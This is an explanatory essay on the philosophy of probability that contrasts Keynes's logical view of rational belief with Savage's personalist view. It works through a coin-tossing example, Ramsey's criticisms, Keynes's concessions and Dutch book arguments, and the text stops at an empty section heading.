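# Subjective Probability in the Weak and Strong Senses: Keynes's Rational Belief and Savage's Personal Belief

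## Two meanings of "subjective" probability

On a subjective view, a probability is a degree of belief. A 70 percent probability of rain measures how confident someone is, or ought to be, that it will rain, and two people may have different probabilities for the same event. Writers have long disagreed about whether the probability is the confidence a person has or the confidence they ought to have. The philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013) pointed out in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper on artificial intelligence that dates from the late 1980s and went online much later, that writers use "subjective" in two ways. They may mean only that a probability is relative to what a person knows, so that any two ideally rational people with the same evidence will agree on it. Or they may mean that no rule of rationality can compel even ideal observers with the same information to agree.

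Kyburg's example of the weak sense was the economist John Maynard Keynes. In *The Meaning of Probability*, the opening chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes allowed that probability "may be called subjective" but denied that it is "subject to human caprice". For the strong sense, Kyburg cited the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Savage was more tentative than Kyburg's summary suggests. He believed that the idea of reasonable people always agreeing "does not correspond even roughly with reality", but admitted he had no strong argument for this. He insisted only that, until somebody shows otherwise, we must be prepared to find that reasoning does not produce complete agreement.

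The labels are easy to confuse because "weak" and "strong" describe how much subjectivity the word carries, and the weak sense places stricter requirements on believers: they must agree whenever their evidence is the same. In the strong sense, they need only keep their own beliefs consistent. Savage similarly said that a view like Keynes's, which he called "necessary", can be seen as an extreme version of his own, with so many criteria of consistency that they leave no room for individual judgment. Keynes's position is usually called the logical view, and Savage's the personalist view. Some writers call Keynes's view "objective", which adds to the confusion. *In Defense of Probability*, Cheeseman's 1985 paper on AI, calls the same probabilities both subjective, because they depend on the believer's information, and objective, because ideal believers who share that information should agree.

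Kyburg thought that many writers lean towards Savage's view, though often with a "bad conscience". Putting a number on a man's choice of tie to go with his suit is different from putting one on a coin landing heads, and people would like to base the number for the tie on something firmer than feeling. Some have tried to ease this discomfort by assigning probabilities to probabilities, which Kyburg considered unnecessary.

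Both senses differ from probability as frequency, which is how often something happens over many trials, regardless of what anyone believes or knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives the example of a coin that has either two heads or two tails, though nobody knows which. The probability of heads is one half as a degree of belief, but either 0 or 1 as a physical fact.

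### Belief, evidence and Bayes's rule

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1. A credence of 1 in a proposition means certainty that it is true, and a credence of 0 means certainty that it is false. The mathematics of probability rests on a few axioms, which the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov put into their standard form in 1933. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) states them, no probability is negative, the whole range of possibilities has probability 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. A person whose credences obey these axioms is coherent. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.4 that it will not is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1.

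Savage defended coherence with an argument about choice, but coherence alone does little to determine which probabilities a person should hold. For a die, it is coherent to give each face a probability of one sixth, but it is also coherent to give the six a probability of one half and each other face one tenth. Infinitely many assignments obey the axioms, and nothing in the axioms favours the equal one.

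To learn from experience a believer also needs conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the supposition of another:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0.

With a fair die, the probability of a one given an odd number is one sixth divided by one half, or one third. Evidence here is whatever a person has learned and now takes as settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains step by step the standard procedure for responding to evidence, called conditionalization. A person who gains evidence sets the probability of every possibility it rules out to zero, then multiplies the other probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. If one remaining possibility was twice as probable as another before, it still is.

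Bayes's rule, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, puts the same step into a form that suits the testing of hypotheses:

P(hypothesis given evidence) = P(evidence given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence).

P(hypothesis) is the prior, the probability before the believer takes the evidence into account, and the result on the left is the posterior. P(evidence given hypothesis), the likelihood, measures how strongly one would expect the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory whose three machines make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, with fault rates of 4, 2 and 4 percent. An inspector picks up a faulty item. Before she knew it was faulty, the probability that it came from the third machine was 3,000 out of 6,000, or 0.5. The machines produce 40, 40 and 120 faulty items a day, so the posterior for the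 third machine is 120 out of 200, or 0.6.

Nobody is likely to dispute the inspector's priors, because they come straight from the production figures. People start to disagree about priors when there are no such figures.

### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose Ruth and Omar watch a stranger toss a coin ten times, and it lands heads eight times. Neither knows anything about the coin that the other doesn't. How probable should each of them consider heads on the next toss?

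The answer depends on what they thought of the coin to begin with. One convenient way to write down such an opinion is as a stock of imaginary earlier tosses, *a* heads and *b* tails, which the believer treats as though they had come before the real ones. The probability of heads on the next toss is then

(a + heads) / (a + b + tosses).

This result comes from applying Bayes's rule to every possible bias of the coin at once. Let *p* be the coin's long-run tendency to land heads. The believer's prior confidence in each value of *p* is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and the likelihood of a particular run of *h* heads and *t* tails is p^h × (1−p)^t. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior has the same form as the prior, with *a + h* in place of *a* and *b + t* in place of *b*. Its mean is the fraction above.

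Ruth starts with *a = b = 1*, so she treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the ten tosses, her probability of heads is 9/12, or 0.75. Omar expects coins to be roughly fair, so he starts with *a = b = 10*. He puts more than nine tenths of his initial belief on biases between 0.3 and 0.7, while Ruth puts four tenths of hers there. After the same tosses, his probability of heads is 18/30, or 0.60.

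Ruth and Omar disagreed before the first toss, even though each gave heads a probability of one half. They differed on how much the result of one toss should change their probability for the next. Ruth's probability for two heads in a row was one third and Omar's was about 0.26, because Ruth would have learned more about the coin from a first head than Omar would. The ten tosses made this difference apparent. Both started with coherent probabilities, updated them by the same rule, and made no arithmetic errors.

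Keynes would say that Omar and Ruth cannot both be right. Because they have the same evidence, including background knowledge, at least one of them must have misjudged how far it supports heads. Keynes held that once the facts that make up our knowledge are given, what is probable "is independent of our opinion". His younger critic Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability*, summed up the consequence by saying that if another man in similar circumstances held a different degree of belief, he would be wrong to do so. Omar and Ruth could each be right relative to what he or she knows if their evidence differed. For example, if Omar had handled coins for years and Ruth had just arrived from somewhere that has none, his twenty imaginary tosses might be a stand-in for real experience.

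It need not be Omar. Ruth's prior is the one behind the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has happened *m* times in a row a probability of (m + 1)/(m + 2) of happening again. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, lists Keynes among those who ridiculed that rule. So it would be a mistake to treat 0.75 as Keynes's own answer, and he might well have rejected both figures.

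Savage would find nothing to correct in Omar's use of twenty imaginary tosses, though he could fault him for inconsistency if he gave heads 0.60 and tails 0.50. He described personalist views as assuming that the individual is "in some ways" reasonable, but allowing two reasonable people with the same evidence to differ in their confidence. He was blunter in *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics* (1958), a lecture to mathematicians in Edinburgh, where he emphasised that probabilities depend on "the opinions of individual people" as well as on their information.

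### Where the views divide

Keynes is right about the coin only if the little that Ruth and Omar know before the first toss settles how they should learn from the tosses. The question of whether evidence can settle a starting probability is called the problem of the priors. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who later tried to build a logic of probability, arrived at a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as (s_j + λ/k)/(s + λ). Here *s* is the number of cases observed, *s_j* is the number of them with the feature in question, and *k* is the number of alternatives. For the coin, *k* is 2, and the formula gives Ruth's 0.75 when λ = 2 and Omar's 0.60 when λ = 20. Their disagreement is therefore about the value of λ. Critics object that any particular choice of λ is arbitrary, which is a problem for a theory that is supposed to be logic.

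The problem is still open. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, proposes first asking what people ought to believe after various kinds of evidence, then working back to the priors that would lead to those beliefs. For the coin, that would mean deciding what someone with an open mind ought to believe after seeing eight heads in ten tosses, and choosing *a* and *b* to match. This helps only if Ruth and Omar can agree more easily on what to believe after the tosses than before them, and it is not obvious that they can.

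Disagreement often fades as evidence accumulates, so a personalist may reply that the starting point hardly matters. If the coin goes on landing heads four times in five, then after 100 tosses Ruth is at 0.79 and Omar at 0.75, and after 1,000 they are less than a hundredth apart. Mathematicians have proved general results of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard worries about them: coherent people must expect to converge, but this does not guarantee that they will, and the long run may be too long to be useful. A third watcher who began with 10,000 imaginary heads and 10,000 imaginary tails would still be at 0.51 after those 1,000 tosses. Later agreement also doesn't help anyone decide what to believe now, after only ten tosses and perhaps with a bet to make.

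That stubborn watcher is also coherent, and coherence allows even stranger beliefs. Suppose someone is certain from the outset that exactly ten of the first twenty tosses will be heads, and thinks every such sequence equally likely. After eight heads in the first ten tosses, she expects only two in the next ten, so she gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.2. She is coherent, but she has learned the opposite lesson from the same tosses as Ruth. The personalist view rules out incoherent beliefs, so the common complaint that it allows any belief is overstated. But a personalist who wants to call the 0.2 unreasonable will need some rule beyond coherence, and any such rule brings the personalist closer to Keynes.

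Even the milder disagreement raises a problem. Suppose Ruth accepts Savage's view that Omar is just as reasonable as she is, on the same evidence. Then she could just as reasonably have started where he did, and it is not clear how she can defend 0.75 except by saying that she happened to start with two imaginary tosses and he with twenty.

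## Keynes's view: probability as a relation between evidence and conclusion

Keynes would not have let Ruth defend 0.75 by appealing to how she happened to start. If what she knows supports heads on the next toss to a definite degree, she can defend 0.75 by showing that it matches that degree, and if it does not match, she ought to drop it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes gives an account of what this support is and how people come to know it. The book grew out of the dissertation that won him a fellowship at King's College, Cambridge, in 1909, after an unsuccessful attempt in 1908. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1922), in *Critical Notices*, called it the best treatise on the logical foundations of the subject. Ramsey, then an undergraduate, was less impressed, and people who discuss Keynes's theory are still answering Ramsey's objections.

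### Support as a logical relation

Keynes discussed the probability of propositions, whereas earlier writers had mostly discussed the probability of events. He always paired a conclusion, *a*, with premises, *h*, which contain the evidence, and wrote the probability of *a* on the evidence *h* as *a/h*. If knowing *h* justifies a rational belief in *a* of degree α, then *a/h* = α. This probability is 1 when *h* proves *a*, 0 when *h* disproves *a*, and between 0 and 1 in every other case.

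Today most people would write P(*a* given *h*) and usually define it as the ratio of two unconditional probabilities, but Keynes had no unconditional probabilities. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, describes probability on this view as a feature of arguments, which a hypothesis has only as the conclusion of an argument. To use Keynes's comparison, calling rain probable leaves out the evidence, just as calling a village three miles away leaves out the starting point.

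It follows that new evidence does not make an earlier probability wrong. Suppose Monday's forecast makes rain on Wednesday very likely and Tuesday's makes it unlikely. Rain is still very likely relative to what people knew on Monday, and anyone who said so then was right. Keynes thought that denying this was as absurd as reaching a village and denying that it had ever been three miles away. A conclusion also may not stay probable when evidence is added. It is likely that a man will live another year given that he is thirty, but not given that he is thirty and has fallen out of an aeroplane.

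The strength of an argument also doesn't depend on whether its conclusion turns out to be true. Peden gives the example of someone who argues that all cats are kind to birds because many known cats, observed in all sorts of circumstances, have been kind to birds. If the known cats were unlike cats in general, the conclusion would be false, but the stated premises would support it just as strongly. Similarly, a false premise does not make a valid deduction invalid.

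Keynes had little to offer anyone who doubted that such a relation exists. He pointed out that when we say Darwin gave good grounds for natural selection, we mean that the evidence supports the theory, whether or not anyone feels inclined to agree with him. This is a fair description of how people talk, but people can talk as though something exists when it doesn't. Keynes also thought that nobody could define the relation in simpler terms, and he admitted that this opinion was "incapable of positive proof".

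### What a believer has to know

Suppose a bag holds three white balls and one black one, and Ruth draws a ball without looking. Keynes called "The ball is white" a primary proposition because it is not about probability. "Given what Ruth knows about the bag, the probability that the ball is white is 3/4" is a secondary proposition because it is about the relation between a primary proposition and some evidence. To have a rational belief of degree 3/4 that the ball is white, Ruth must know both the facts about the bag and the secondary proposition.

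Her belief is still rational if the ball turns out to be black. A man who is sure the ball is white because white is his lucky colour does not believe it rationally, even if he is right. So a rational belief can be false, but the secondary proposition behind it has to be true, and the believer has to know it. On Keynes's theory, people can be rationally uncertain about the ball only because they are certain of that secondary proposition.

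Ruth can sometimes come to know the secondary proposition by calculating one probability from others, but the calculation has to start somewhere, and Keynes thought it starts from relations that people simply see. Coates, in *Keynes, Wittgenstein, and Probability in the Tractatus*, quotes his claim that "we possess some power of direct inspection" and traces it to the Cambridge philosophers G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell, who had treated logical relations as real things that the mind can apprehend. Keynes concluded that logic "can never be made purely mechanical" and can only break an argument into steps simple enough for someone to see that each one holds.

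Keynes granted that probability "may be called subjective" in the sense that people have different evidence. He also allowed that some people have more "logical intuition" than others, so they are better able to see what the evidence supports, and that there may be relations of probability that no human being can perceive. But he held that once a person's evidence and the relations they can perceive are given, probability does not depend on opinion or caprice.

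The second concession matters because Omar might know every fact that Ruth knows and still not see how far those facts support heads. If the belief that is rational for him depends partly on what he can see, then two people with the same evidence can differ without either being irrational. Only ideal believers, who miss nothing, would have to agree, so Keynes's theory needs the word "ideally", which Kyburg was careful to include in his definition of the weak sense.

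*Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010), a review of the book for statisticians, places Keynes on the more subjective side, with Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who thought that people may hold whatever probabilities they like as long as they are coherent. Keynes and de Finetti both connected probability with degrees of belief, but calling them both subjective obscures their opposite views on whether evidence dictates the degree.

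### Probabilities without numbers

Keynes thought that most bodies of evidence do not determine a numerical probability. Some people thought the insurance market at Lloyd's of London proved that every risk has one, because its underwriters would quote a figure for almost anything. In August 1912 they asked 60 percent to insure against Woodrow Wilson's winning the American presidential election, 30 percent for William Taft and 20 percent for Theodore Roosevelt. Those figures add up to 110, so a broker who sold the same amount of each was sure of a 10 percent profit, whether or not any of the prices was an accurate probability. When the ship *Waratah* disappeared in South African waters, the rate for reinsuring her went from 75 to 83 to 78 percent as searchers set out and wreckage turned up. Keynes could not believe that reason had determined those figures.

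Keynes doubted that two equally intelligent brokers with the same evidence would always name the same price. Such a disagreement is consistent with two interpretations. A personalist could say that reasonable people can assign different probabilities on the same evidence, while Keynes concluded that the evidence fixes no number, so each broker has to make one up.

A 1911 court case is a clearer example of Keynes's view that a probability depends on the evidence and may have no numerical value. A newspaper held a beauty competition and received 6,000 photographs. Readers were to vote for fifty finalists, and a judge would then choose twelve winners. One finalist sued because she had not been given a reasonable opportunity to meet the judge. The Court of Appeal put the average finalist's chance of winning at about one in four and upheld the jury's award of £100. Keynes thought this was rough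 justice. The woman had come top in her district, which made her chance better than that of finalists who had not, though nobody could say by how much. Her chance also depended on the judge's taste in faces. One in four was therefore her probability on only part of the evidence, and her probability on all of it had no numerical value.

Keynes held that some probabilities cannot even be put in order. He asks the reader to imagine three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. The first set is the largest, the second varies the irrelevant conditions most carefully, and the third supports the generalisation with the widest scope. He saw no way to say which generalisation is the most probable. The same difficulty can arise when someone decides whether to take an umbrella on a walk. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than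 not, nor less likely, nor equally likely. The walker may then let "Caprice" decide about the umbrella and waste no more time on it. This does not conflict with Keynes's claim that probability is free of caprice, because the walker decides only about the umbrella on a whim, while how far the barometer and the clouds support rain is the same for everyone.

Keynes explained all this by treating probability as an order instead of a quantity. One probability is greater than another if it lies between the other and certainty. But there may be several paths from impossibility to certainty, and two probabilities on different paths may have no order between them. He compared this to the likeness between books. A book bound in blue morocco leather is more like one in red morocco than a book in blue calf is, and so is a book in red calf. But no fact settles whether the blue morocco or the red calf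 is more like the red morocco, because the first matches it only in leather and the second only in colour.

We can rank two probabilities when they concern the same conclusion and one rests on the same evidence as the other plus a single favourable fact. We can assign numbers when the evidence divides the possibilities into equally probable alternatives, like the four balls in Ruth's bag. Keynes's rule for recognising such cases, the principle of indifference, has problems of its own. Zappia suggests in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years* that we can treat people with non-numerical probabilities as if their probabilities were intervals, which is close to how some modern theories represent them.

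If the ten tosses of the coin are a case of this kind, neither 0.75 nor 0.60 is right, because Ruth and Omar have both claimed more precision than their evidence allows. Keynes could still insist that the evidence supports heads equally for both of them, but they might have to agree only that heads is more likely than tails. This makes the weak sense of "subjective" easier to accept than it first seemed, but also less useful to anyone who has to decide what odds to take.

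### The weight of an argument

Keynes saw that a probability does not measure how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose one urn has equal numbers of black and white balls, and another has an unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half from either urn. But Keynes said that the argument about the first urn has more weight, because it rests on more knowledge.

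Relevant evidence always adds weight, even when it lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. If one witness places a suspect at the scene of a crime and another places him across town, the probability of his guilt may end up unchanged, although the court now has more evidence. Keynes described weight, metaphorically, as the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability as the difference between them. He thought that weights, like probabilities, could not always be measured or compared.

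The coin shows why weight might matter. Ruth gives heads a probability of 0.50 before the first toss, and she would give it 0.50 again after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. A head on the first toss would raise her probability to 0.67, but one more head after the hundred tosses would raise it only to about 0.505. Omar's twenty imaginary tosses make him behave from the beginning like someone whose opinion already has some weight. If those tosses are not based on real experience, his opinion has no weight in Keynes's sense, and this may be the fairest complaint Keynes could make about him. Ruth's two imaginary tosses are open to the same complaint on a smaller scale.

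Keynes thought it was a mistake to explain weight as the probability that a probability is correct. If *a/h* is one half, it stays one half when more evidence comes in, and the new evidence gives *a* another probability. He also warned against confusing weight with a small margin of error. The margin usually shrinks as evidence accumulates, but not always. Someone who is unsure whether a quantity is 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 and then learns that it cannot be 6 or 7 knows more, but the remaining values may be more spread out than before.

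Keynes was "uncertain as to how much importance to attach to" the weight of an argument. If people should act on weighty arguments, they should collect more evidence before they act. But at some point more evidence is not worth the trouble of collecting, and he knew of no principle for deciding when that point has been reached.

### What Ramsey could not see

Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, complained that Keynes had too many probability relations and had misunderstood why some seem to lack numbers, though he did not publicly deny that such relations exist. On Keynes's axioms there is a probability relation between almost any two propositions, even "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". Giving such a pair the value one half leads to contradictions, since "My carpet is red" and "My carpet is green" would also get one half by the same reasoning, and the three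 would add up to more than 1. Keynes would say that this probability has no number, whereas Ramsey said that there is no probability, because the two propositions have nothing to do with each other. Gerrard (2023), in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, replies that Keynes allowed for missing probabilities elsewhere in the book and had a definition of irrelevance that covers such cases. Either way, the objection concerns how widely the theory applies and does not affect the coin example.

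Ramsey also objected that a probability might have a number that we are not clever enough to work out. He compared Keynes to a surveyor who is so afraid of getting the heights of mountains wrong that he decides heights are relative to surveyors' instruments, and gives a mountain hidden in mist a "non-numerical height". But Ramsey was assuming what he needed to show, that the probability has a number at all. We know what it would be to measure the mountain on a clear day. Keynes's point was that nobody has ever described a method, however laborious, for measuring how strongly black clouds and a high barometer together support rain. If no such method is even conceivable, the probability may have no number.

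In 1926 Ramsey went further in *Truth and Probability*, arguing that these relations do not seem to exist. He called this the more fundamental and obvious criticism. Keynes had said that people can perceive the relations in at least some cases, but Ramsey said he could not. He suspected that nobody else could either, because people agree so little about which relation holds between any two propositions.

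Ramsey's failure to perceive the probability relation does not prove that it doesn't exist, and Keynes had already allowed that people differ in their ability to perceive such relations. But Keynes had no definition of the relation and no proof that it exists, so he relied on his readers to recognise it. A reader who looks for it and finds nothing therefore lacks the main reason for believing in it.

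Ramsey then observed that people agree about probabilities in complicated cases but not in the simplest ones. Everyone says that the probability of a coin landing heads is one half, but the evidence for this is a great mass of experience with coins and tossing that none of us could fully state. If probability is a logical relation, its value should be easiest to see between simple propositions such as "This is red" and "That is blue", yet nobody claims to be sure what it is. Ramsey compared this to people who have all mastered geometry but cannot tell a round object from a square one.

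Keynes claimed that we see these relations, not that we prove what they are, so it is fair to ask why we see them least clearly when the statements are simplest. Some short statements in arithmetic took centuries to prove, which shows that simple statements can be hard to reason about, but it doesn't explain why the relations between them should be hard to see.

A better reply is that the red and blue things have a non-numerical probability, so there is no number to see. Ramsey expected this answer and thought it led to a paradox. Suppose the conclusion is "This is red", and the evidence is that this is round and that a billion other round things have all been red. Anyone who trusts induction must think this probability comparable with ordinary numbers. Yet with no other round things as evidence, it supposedly was not comparable. So there must be a point, "say after 233 instances", at which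 it suddenly becomes comparable. Keynes can avoid this jump if we picture the probability as a range that starts wide and narrows as instances accumulate. Its lower end will pass one half at some point, but it will have risen gradually. Keynes did sometimes place a probability between two numerical ones, though he did not develop this idea into an answer to Ramsey.

Ramsey also described what he did when someone asked him what probability one proposition gave another. He imagined that he knew only the first and guessed how confident he would then be of the second, rather than contemplating the two and looking for a relation between them. He might also consider what a wiser man would think, but he was still thinking about somebody's confidence. This proves little against Keynes, because the relation could exist even if people estimate it from their own confidence, just as a table has a length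 even though people judge it by how long it looks.

The most damaging objection concerns a passage in which Keynes made the rational degree of belief relative to human powers. Without that limit, he wrote, we are "altogether adrift in the unknown", because we could never know what relations beyond our comprehension would justify. Ramsey could not reconcile this with the rest of the book. If the relation between evidence and conclusion determines how strongly we ought to believe the conclusion, human powers are irrelevant, and we cannot say how strongly to believe it unless we know the relation. But if human powers determine the degree of belief, the relation seems redundant.

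Keynes could avoid this problem by separating two things he had conflated: how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, and how confident a person of limited insight may reasonably be in it. Peden reads Keynes as having already separated them, since Peden treats Keynes's probabilities as relations that guide rational belief but are distinct from it. The relation is then the same for everyone, but it no longer determines what Ruth and Omar each ought to believe unless they can see it.

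A smaller objection is about memory. If Ramsey thinks he remembers something but isn't sure, this surely gives him some ground for believing it. But on Keynes's theory, a probable belief has to rest on an argument from things the believer knows for certain, and here there is no such argument. Keynes had admitted in the *Treatise* that his theory needs modification if there is such a thing as "probable knowledge". A defender can accept this as a limit on what the theory covers.

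### Whether there is anything to see

Most of these objections are about how we could know the relation, but two others are about whether it exists. Keynes presented probability as an extension of deductive logic, with proof as the strongest case and weaker support below it. Ramsey thought that this misdescribed deduction. In a valid deduction, the premises already contain the conclusion, so anyone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion contradicts himself. Someone who accepts that the coin landed heads eight times in ten but denies that it will land heads next does not contradict himself. It makes no sense to say that the premises partly contain "heads next time". So whatever connects the ten tosses to the next one is not a weaker version of what connects premises to conclusion in a proof.

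Ramsey's second point was that Keynes could not explain why his relations should obey the rules of probability, for example why the strengths of support for *a* and for *not-a* should add up to exactly 1. Keynes had written the rules of addition and multiplication into his definitions. Ramsey called this a logical mistake, since the definitions work only if one has already assumed the corresponding axioms. If probabilities are instead degrees of belief, the rules follow from the requirement that a person's beliefs be consistent. Ramsey argued for this by treating belief as a readiness to bet.

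Neither point proves that the relation does not exist, since Keynes could say that support is a relation of its own kind and that its laws are basic facts about it. But then he is asking people to accept a relation that nobody can define, that many cannot perceive, and whose laws have no explanation, when a rival account explains the same laws without it. That is a strong reason to doubt that the relation exists, and it would remain even if people were better at perceiving the relation.

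Ludwig Wittgenstein, another Cambridge philosopher, had already tried to do without Keynes's probability relation. In 1919 he wrote to Keynes that his own manuscript contained a few lines on probability which, he believed, "solve the essential question". Keynes added two exclamation marks to the letter. Coates argues that these lines, in the *Tractatus* (1921), were partly aimed at a theory like Keynes's. Wittgenstein's probabilities come from counting the rows of a truth table, which lists every combination of truth and falsehood for a set of propositions, so they need no extra relation. If a table covers eleven tosses of a coin, treated as independent propositions, only two rows remain once the first ten results are known, one with heads on the eleventh toss and one with tails. The probability of heads is therefore one half, even after ten heads in a row. Such probabilities undoubtedly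 exist, but Ramsey noticed that a system of this kind gives no justification for learning from experience.

### How much Keynes conceded

In January 1922 Keynes wrote to Broad that Ramsey and other young men at Cambridge could raise "some very damaging criticisms", but that he was very confident they were wrong. Four years later he told the German translator of the *Treatise* that a great deal in it was unsatisfactory. Gerrard, who quotes both letters, thinks the second shows that Keynes had already accepted Ramsey's main argument. The letter only weakly supports this, because in it Keynes discusses frequency theories and what he called vague knowledge, but not probability as consistent belief.

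Keynes answered Ramsey publicly in 1931, after Ramsey had died at twenty-six, and reprinted the answer in *Essays in Biography* (1933). He agreed that the calculus of probabilities is a set of rules for keeping our degrees of belief consistent. The degrees of belief themselves, he wrote, are "part of our human outfit", perhaps given to us by natural selection, and are more like perception and memory than like formal logic. On these points he conceded, "So far I yield to Ramsey – I think he is right." But he did not think that Ramsey had managed to distinguish rational degrees of belief from belief in general, or that calling induction a useful mental habit fully explained it.

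Scholars have disagreed ever since about how much Keynes conceded to Ramsey. According to Gerrard, Bateman holds that Keynes gave up his old theory and accepted that probabilities are subjective degrees of belief. Carabelli thinks he was paying lip service and never substantially changed his mind. O'Donnell reads him as granting only that Ramsey's results follow from Ramsey's axioms. Runde and Davis take a middle position, that Keynes gave up the logical relations but still believed that many probabilities have no numerical value. Gerrard himself considers the dispute too narrow and thinks Keynes mainly took from Ramsey an interest in the habits of thought that serve people well.

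O'Donnell's reading is hard to reconcile with Keynes's words, because Keynes endorsed the idea that our starting beliefs may come from natural selection, which does not follow from anyone's axioms. Carabelli's reading gains some support from the fact that an obituarist may be generous to a dead friend, but Keynes had privately admitted his dissatisfaction with the book while Ramsey was alive. The middle position seems the best supported, although it relies partly on what Keynes left out. He never mentioned Ramsey's method of measuring belief by bets, and Gerrard infers that he had not accepted it as a reason to abandon non-numerical probabilities.

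Even on Bateman's reading, Keynes's later view differed from Savage's. Keynes still wanted to say that some coherent beliefs are more rational than others, though he no longer had an account of what makes them so.

### Defenders since Keynes

Other philosophers continued to treat probability as a relation between evidence and conclusion after Keynes himself had wavered. Peden traces the idea through five of them, including Kyburg, and argues that its survival in such different theories shows how robust it is. The economist Roy Harrod, who had studied with Keynes, held that every probability has a precise value, but that we usually cannot know it because the evidence is too complicated. Ramsey had argued almost exactly this against Keynes in 1922. Peden thinks it makes little practical difference whether the value doesn't exist or just can't be known. It makes some difference to Ruth and Omar,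 because on Harrod's view at most one of them has the right figure, while on Keynes's there may be no right figure.

Frederick Benenson, writing in the 1980s, set the probability equal to the frequency in the evidence. His rule gives 0.80 for eight heads in ten tosses, a figure that neither Ruth nor Omar reached, and 1 for a single toss that landed heads. To avoid the absurd conclusion that we should then be certain of heads, Benenson said that such a probability should guide belief only when the sample is large, though he never said how large. Separating probability from rational belief in this way protects the theory, but it makes the relation irrelevant for small samples, where people most need advice. The variety that Peden counts in the idea's favour also supports one of Ramsey's complaints, because even people who are convinced that the relation exists disagree about its value for ten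 tosses of a coin.

Maher, in *A Conception of Inductive Logic*, instead begins with an ordinary meaning of the word "probability", which he calls inductive probability. He sets out to replace this vague concept with a similar but precise one, a mathematical function that the logician defines. Maher argues that the usual objections, that logical probabilities do not exist or are arbitrary, do not apply to such a project. He is right about existence, since a function exists once someone has defined it. But someone else can define another function, and the two may give different answers about the coin. Then we have to ask which better fits the ordinary concept, and if that concept is too vague to settle this, Ruth and Omar can each pick a definition that suits them.

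Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), defends the existence of evidential probability. He takes a person's evidence to be everything the person knows, and holds that a hypothesis has a probability on that evidence which need not match the confidence of any actual or ideal believer. He does not define the measure behind these probabilities, because he thinks a concept can be useful before anyone has defined it or found a way to calculate with it. He also thinks that people cannot always tell what they know, so they cannot always tell what their evidence supports.

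Ramsey's report that he could not perceive the relation therefore doesn't count against Williamson's view, because Williamson never said that Ramsey would perceive it. The view does less to explain why we should believe in a measure that we cannot define and often cannot find out. If Williamson is right, Omar may also be mistaken about the coin without he or Ruth being able to discover it.

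## Savage's view: personal probability limited only by coherence

For a personalist, Omar's probability for heads is how confident Omar is in heads, and there is no further fact about what the evidence supports that he or Ruth could be mistaken about. But nobody can measure their own confidence to two decimal places by introspection, so a personalist has to explain what makes Omar's probability 0.60 and not 0.55. In the 1920s, Ramsey and de Finetti independently answered that the difference lies in what he would do, especially in which bets he would accept.

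### Measuring belief by betting

In *On rereading Savage*, Pawitan and Lee (2021) compare the method of measuring degree of belief to the way two greedy children share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if a certain politician wins re-election, and Patrick decides whether John must buy or sell the ticket at that price. Suppose John's confidence in a win is 0.25, so he thinks the ticket is worth $25. If he names $10, Patrick can make him sell it for less than he thinks it is worth. If he names $40, Patrick can make him buy it for more. His safest price is $25, and dividing this by the $100 prize gives his degree of belief.

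This works only if John values money in proportion to its amount, which is roughly true of small sums but not of large ones. He must also know nothing about what Patrick believes. If he knew that Patrick was sure the politician would win, he would name a price close to $100.

Betting also gives a reason to be coherent. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.60 to rain tomorrow and 0.60 to no rain. She will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it does not. She spends 1.20 and gets back 1, so she loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If she assigns each outcome 0.40 instead, a bookmaker can buy both tickets from her for 0.80 and collect 1, and she again loses 0.20.

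The same method enforces the addition rule. Suppose she gives rain 0.30, snow 0.20 and "rain or snow" 0.60, and is sure it will not do both. A bookmaker sells her the "rain or snow" ticket for 0.60 and buys the separate tickets from her for 0.50 in total. She pays out on one of the separate tickets whatever she wins on the first, so she always loses 0.10.

Coherence is enough to protect her, because by a coherent person's own probabilities, any bet or set of bets at her own odds has an expected gain of zero. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so no such set can exist. Ramsey mentioned the danger of a Dutch book only in passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, and people have argued ever since about what he meant it to show.

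The Dutch book argument does not show that two people should agree. A bookmaker could buy a ticket on heads from Omar for 0.60, sell one to Ruth for 0.75, and keep 0.15 however the coin lands. Ruth and Omar would lose that 0.15 between them, but neither would be sure to lose individually. Unless they pool their money, neither has a reason to move towards the other's probability.

### Whether people must take both sides

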